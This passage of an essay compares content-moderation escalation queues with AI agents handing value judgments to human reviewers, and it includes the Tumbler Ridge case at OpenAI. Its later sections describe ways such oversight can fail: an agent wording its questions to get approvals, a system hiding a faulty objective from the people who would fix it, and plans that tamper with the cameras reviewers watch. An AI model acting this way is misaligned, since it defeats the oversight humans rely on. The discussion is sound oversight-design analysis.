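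A platform can ask a model to escalate doubtful posts, or it can escalate posts on which two models disagree. Both methods should catch disputes like the one over rudeness. They won't catch a post that every model confidently gets wrong, and somebody still has to answer the questions that are escalated. In March, Meta said it planned to strengthen its own specialist team. By November, according to Harrison Dupré's account of the Guardian's report, employees couldn't find some of the teams they needed.

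Users could supply some of the missing context. The Oversight Board says in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that people should be told whether a human or a machine removed their post, and should have a chance to explain the post on appeal. A language model could take such an explanation into account far better than an older classifier could. Some users will lie, for example by claiming that the person they insulted is an old friend, so a human would still have to check at least a sample of the explanations that succeed.

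It is less clear where future specialists will come from. Meta relies on its most experienced reviewers to judge whether the models are right, and they presumably gained that experience by reviewing many ordinary posts. The models are now taking over that work. Meta could keep a few percent of ordinary posts for human reviewers and give them enough time to ask questions, which would cost little compared with the reported savings.

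## Applying the experience to AI systems that defer value judgments

Meta still needs people who can judge whether its models are right about posts. A company that uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, will need people who can judge much more unusual things, such as a plan to reorganise its records. In 2016, researchers proposed that AI systems should hand some of these decisions to humans, and their proposal closely resembles a moderation queue.

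### Asking when the examples run out

Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine will do what its programmers specified, even if the specification fits their intentions badly. Since nobody can write down everything that people value, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) expect in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that AI systems will learn these values from examples. But the examples will leave some questions open. In a well-known parable, the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to recognise bright pictures, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud.

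Taylor and colleagues want a system that can detect when its training data lacks a relevant kind of example, such as Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask a human. They call this inductive ambiguity identification. The system should ask only when necessary, because otherwise people might as well do the work themselves.

KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is one method for deciding when a system should ask a human. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples so far. If all the hypotheses give the same answer in a new case, it uses that answer. If their answers differ, it asks a human and discards the hypotheses that the human's answer contradicts.

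Suppose a system has seen a certain slur only in hateful posts, and people removed them all. Three rules fit these examples: remove every post with the word, allow people to use it about themselves, or allow any friendly use. When our greeting arrives, only the friendly-use rule would leave it up, so the system asks a human. If she leaves it up, only the friendly-use rule remains. If she removes it, the system drops that rule and needs to ask one more question, about people who use the word about themselves. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so choosing among N rules takes at most N − 1 questions.

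If one of the rules is right and the human always answers correctly, the system never makes a mistake. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees this strong, and they reject a method that would be right 95% of the time, because a single error could be too harmful. Content moderation falls far short of this standard.

They acknowledge that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is right. Conflicts of values cause another problem. Suppose one reviewer leaves the greeting up and another, who finds the word degrading, removes an identical one. The first answer eliminates the two stricter rules, the second eliminates the friendly-use rule, and the system has no rules left. It would need some way to represent disagreement among people. A disagreement between hypotheses, like a middling classifier score, doesn't show whether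 the system lacks a fact or whether nobody has made the value judgment yet.

A system can also hold back by staying close to familiar cases. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a screwdriver. It might make an extremely tiny one, which is cheap to make and technically counts. They would prefer it to have a "conservative concept" that excludes such oddities but still allows more than exact copies. One option is for the system to accept only what is unambiguously a screwdriver. It could then use the same test of ambiguity to decide when to act and when to hold back or ask. They admit that it isn't clear what a reasonable conservative concept would be. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the institute where they worked, lists ambiguous examples and edge cases among six problems with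 highly capable systems.

### Learning from decided cases

People's answers to a system's questions could later serve as precedents. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, members of the public and language models assemble a collection of cases to guide an AI system alongside written principles. OpenAI funded the project through a programme on democratic input to AI.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the main attraction of this approach is that people can often agree about a case when they can't agree on a principle or what it means. The paper describes how researchers wrote five possible kinds of response to a case, ranging from a warning that a request breaks the rules to a specific answer with facts. Its author has since begun working with the team behind the approach, so the account is sympathetic.

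But people who agree on one case may disagree on a similar one. Two people may both want to leave our greeting up, one because she favours free speech and the other because the writer belongs to the group that the word insults. When a friend from outside the group uses the same greeting, they will disagree, and the precedent can't settle the new case because they had different reasons for the first decision. A repository should therefore record the reasons for each answer, including those that conflict.

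An agent also needs examples of cases in which going ahead was right. If it consulted only the plans people had rejected, it might refuse harmless ones that look similar. The one-sided examples in the Bluesky experiments carried the same risk.

### From posts to plans

Nearly every task in moderation has a counterpart in a system of this kind.

| In content moderation | For an AI agent | What may be harder |
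|---|---|---|
| A policy team writes rules for posts | Developers write principles and choose training examples | They can't list every possible action |
| Thresholds select posts for review | A test of ambiguity decides when the agent asks | There may be no similar cases to check the test against |
| Software ranks the queue by likely harm | Software ranks questions by what is at stake | The agent may supply the estimate of the stakes |
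| Two reviewers judge the same post | Several people answer the same question | Each may need an hour |
| Auditors check hurried decisions | Auditors check approvals | They may not understand the plan either |
| Specialists make exceptions | Someone can authorise an unusual action | That person has to know the subject as well as the rules |
| Users appeal | People affected by an action object to it | They may not know that an agent caused it |

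Moderation works at scale mostly because posts resemble earlier posts, so one human decision can guide thousands of others. Taylor and colleagues point out that learning systems are useful partly because they find solutions their programmers wouldn't have thought of. The better an agent is at finding such solutions, the less its plans will resemble anything people have already approved. It can also be confidently wrong about those plans, as a classifier can be about a new use of an old insult. People also adapt to the system. In one version of the tank story, the Soviets start disguising their tanks once they learn about the network. A supplier might similarly learn which prices a purchasing agent accepts without asking anyone.

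An agent's mistakes are also harder to undo. A platform can usually restore a post it removed, though it can't undo 56 million views of an intimate video. An agent might delete the only copy of a database. The earlier threshold calculation treated a harmful post as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary review, so it was worth asking a person once the chance of harm exceeded 10%. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad, it is worth asking above 0.1%. To confirm that an agent's error rate is that low, its developers would need about 3,000 similar cases without a single error, and for a new kind of action they have none. For some permanent actions, a rule that the agent must always ask is probably safer than a threshold.

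An agent does have one advantage in that it can often wait. A post has to be either up or down while it is in the queue, but a database can usually stay where it is for another day. Waiting can be harmful, though, for example if the agent is supposed to be stopping a cyberattack.

A reviewer may also be unable to judge what she sees, however much time she has. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. A person much more intelligent than the system could still fail to spot that it had plagiarised a novel, because copying a book is easier than detecting the copy. One suggestion is to train the system to submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books it drew on. But nobody knows what a report must contain to reveal a kind of misconduct the developers didn't think of.

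*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more extreme case. A system chooses plans whose predicted results look good on camera, and one of the plans works by tampering with the cameras. A reviewer who judges that plan by the predicted footage will approve it, whether she has 30 seconds or a week. Moderators don't face quite the same problem because they can see the post itself, even though they often lack context.

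An agent also writes the question it escalates. If it wants to free up storage, it could ask, "May I remove inactive accounts to save $2 million a year?" or "May I delete the photographs of 40,000 people who haven't logged in for two years, some of whom have died?" Both questions describe the same action, but the second will surely get more refusals.

This can go wrong even if the agent has no intention to deceive. If training rewards it for finishing tasks, and it can finish only after someone says yes, training will favour whatever wording gets a yes. Taylor and colleagues also argue that a system with a faulty objective could have an incentive to hide the fault from people who would repair it. Developers could have the action described by a separate model that isn't rewarded for approvals, and show reviewers the actual commands as well. They could also write a random sample of questions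 in two ways and put each version to different people. If a fifth of the answers changed with the wording, many decisions would depend on how the question was phrased.

### Questions from 30,000 agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent asked one question an hour, people would have to answer 720,000 questions a day. An ordinary pace for a moderator is 700 decisions in an eight-hour shift, or one every 41 seconds.

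| Assumption | Questions for people each day | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|
| 700 answers per reviewer | 720,000 | about 1,030 |
| Half an hour per question | 720,000 | 45,000 |
| Half an hour, but earlier answers settle 99% of questions | 7,200 | 450 |
| The same, with three people answering each question | 7,200 | 1,350 |

With two days off a week, the company would need 40% more staff than this. One question an hour is an invented rate, and a coding agent might need far fewer answers about values. But the table shows that a company would face strong pressure to answer quickly, since at half an hour per question it would employ more reviewers than agents.

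The agents would ask fewer questions if they stopped to wait for answers. An agent that works for an hour and then waits half an hour for its answer asks 16 questions a day instead of 24. This would cut the total to 480,000 and the staff to 30,000, one for each agent. But a third of the agents would be idle at any moment, so their owner would want either faster answers or fewer questions.

Reusing earlier answers saves by far the most work, but it can also introduce new mistakes. If 1% of the 712,800 reused answers don't fit the new case, the agents will make about 7,100 mistakes a day, which is nearly the number of questions people answered. No reviewer will see these cases, because the system treated them as settled.

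Lykouris and Weng suggest that their queueing results also apply to other work that relies on scarce human reviewers. Their rule sends fewer cases to people when the queue is long. This makes sense for posts that soon lose their audience, but an AI agent following the rule would go ahead on a busy afternoon with something it would have asked about at night. If the action is permanent, the agent should still ask when the queue is long, and wait longer for the answer.

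The reviewers could also get into the habit of saying yes. If 1% of the questions describe something an agent shouldn't do, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time, which is above the 95% accuracy target that Facebook's contractor set in Phoenix.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

AI companies already pass some difficult decisions to people. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), software looks for ChatGPT users who are planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small trained team. The team can ban accounts, and if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. OpenAI said it wasn't reporting self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious to learn about the police referrals.

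The question here is what to do about a user, not what the AI system should do next, so the process is closer to moderation than to the 2016 proposal. But it still involves a value judgment, and one case has shown how OpenAI handled it.

In June 2025, two months before OpenAI published that description, its software flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to tell the Canadian police. Others doubted that the messages met the legal and internal standards for doing so. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and the company banned the account.

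OpenAI's threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. On February 10, 2026, the user killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and that OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the attack.

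A report to the police might not have prevented this. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and the authorities had temporarily removed firearms from it. The automated system had flagged the account and employees had argued for a referral, so any mistake the company made was in setting the threshold or in deciding whether the case met it.

The employees had to estimate how likely an attack was, which is a question of fact. They also needed to know how likely an attack has to be before a company should tell the police what someone has typed in private. Suppose 1,000 users write equally alarming messages and one of them will attack somebody. Reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who would have harmed nobody. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless report, OpenAI should report all 1,000. If it is only 100 times as bad,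 OpenAI should report none of them. More evidence about the users could change the estimated odds of an attack, but it can't settle how much worse a missed attack is than a needless report.

After the attack, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. Facebook's old threat test, which counted such details, had a similar flaw. OpenAI added that it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. But it said this knowing that the user had killed people, and it is harder to judge how many harmless users the new criteria would flag. OpenAI didn't answer repeated questions from Global News about when it had made the changes.

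Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon then asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A published result would have answered much of that question. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would at least move part of the value judgment outside the company. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that openness about these decisions matters more than an increase in police reports.

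By April, the process had several levels. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss a case, act on it or escalate it. Riskier cases are investigated for longer using structured criteria, mental health experts help with difficult ones, and users can appeal a ban. In May, OpenAI also announced changes to help ChatGPT itself recognise risk that emerges over time. As described, the process lets a reviewer consider far more context than a Facebook contractor in Phoenix could. But OpenAI didn't publish how many conversations reach each level or how long reviewers have for them.

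Lawsuits now concern who made the decision in 2025. The parents of a wounded girl sued in March, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Thirty more complaints, filed in September, claim that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and politics team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that politics or public relations play any part. British Columbia has also sued, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

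The complaints are allegations, and Kwon has an interest in denying them. The Oversight Board had a similar worry about government-relations staff in cross-check. A company that wants outsiders to trust its decisions should record who made each one and why, and let someone independent read the record.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. The referrals would be most of the cases investigated if reviewers had looked at 300, but fewer than one in a thousand if they had looked at 300,000. A first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's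 *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be most useful if it included the cases that reviewers escalated but OpenAI decided not to report.

### Writing the threats yourself

Someone also has to test whether a system escalates when it should, and for violent subjects this means inventing violent conversations. Companies employ "red-teamers" for this kind of work. Unlike moderators, who read threats that other people wrote, red-teamers have to write the threats themselves, keep changing them until the model produces something harmful, document the result and start again.

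Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing a malicious role can itself cause harm. For example, a red-teamer might have to adopt the views and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will produce racist material. Testers draw on their own experience to find problems, so those best able to recognise an insult may also be the most hurt by it. In an earlier study and in press interviews, red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD.

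Much of the other evidence is indirect. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, although they knew she didn't exist. The effect was weaker when she communicated only by text, which is how many red-teamers work. Pendse and colleagues also cite studies of soldiers who killed people and of slaughterhouse workers, but those jobs are very different from typing to a chatbot. In Anthropic's own study, red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. Some testers have clearly suffered, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

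Pendse and colleagues look for ways to protect red-teamers in the habits of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators. Looser confidentiality rules might help moderators but are harder to arrange for red-teamers, some of whom must keep their findings secret. A company could still let red-teamers discuss how the work affects them without letting them reveal how to break the model.

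### What has already run at scale

An optimist can point out that moderation already runs at an enormous scale and that agents could use much the same systems. An AI company might also have fewer questions to answer and more money to spend on each. With enough precedents to settle recurring questions, 450 well-paid people could spend half an hour on each new question from 30,000 agents. The dozen OpenAI employees involved evidently thought about the Tumbler Ridge account and disagreed about it.

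A pessimist would expect AI systems that defer value judgments to follow the same path as moderation, which also began with small teams using their judgment. As the number of posts grew, rules and quotas replaced much of that judgment, and someone had a reason for each change. The number of agents is also growing quickly, and each one costs its owner money while it waits for an answer.

The evidence better supports the pessimistic view. Meta mostly scaled up the delivery of posts to people who couldn't make exceptions. An AI company would have to watch for the same decline in judgment, and it couldn't detect this from its ordinary figures on speed and agreement, because reviewers who follow a simple rule are fast and agree with each other.

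The company could instead slip in test questions that no reviewer should settle alone, such as a plan missing a crucial fact or a choice that would benefit one group of customers at another's expense. If reviewers escalated 80 of every 100 such questions in the first month and only 30 a year later, the company would know that they had stopped using their judgment, even if every question still got an answer on time.
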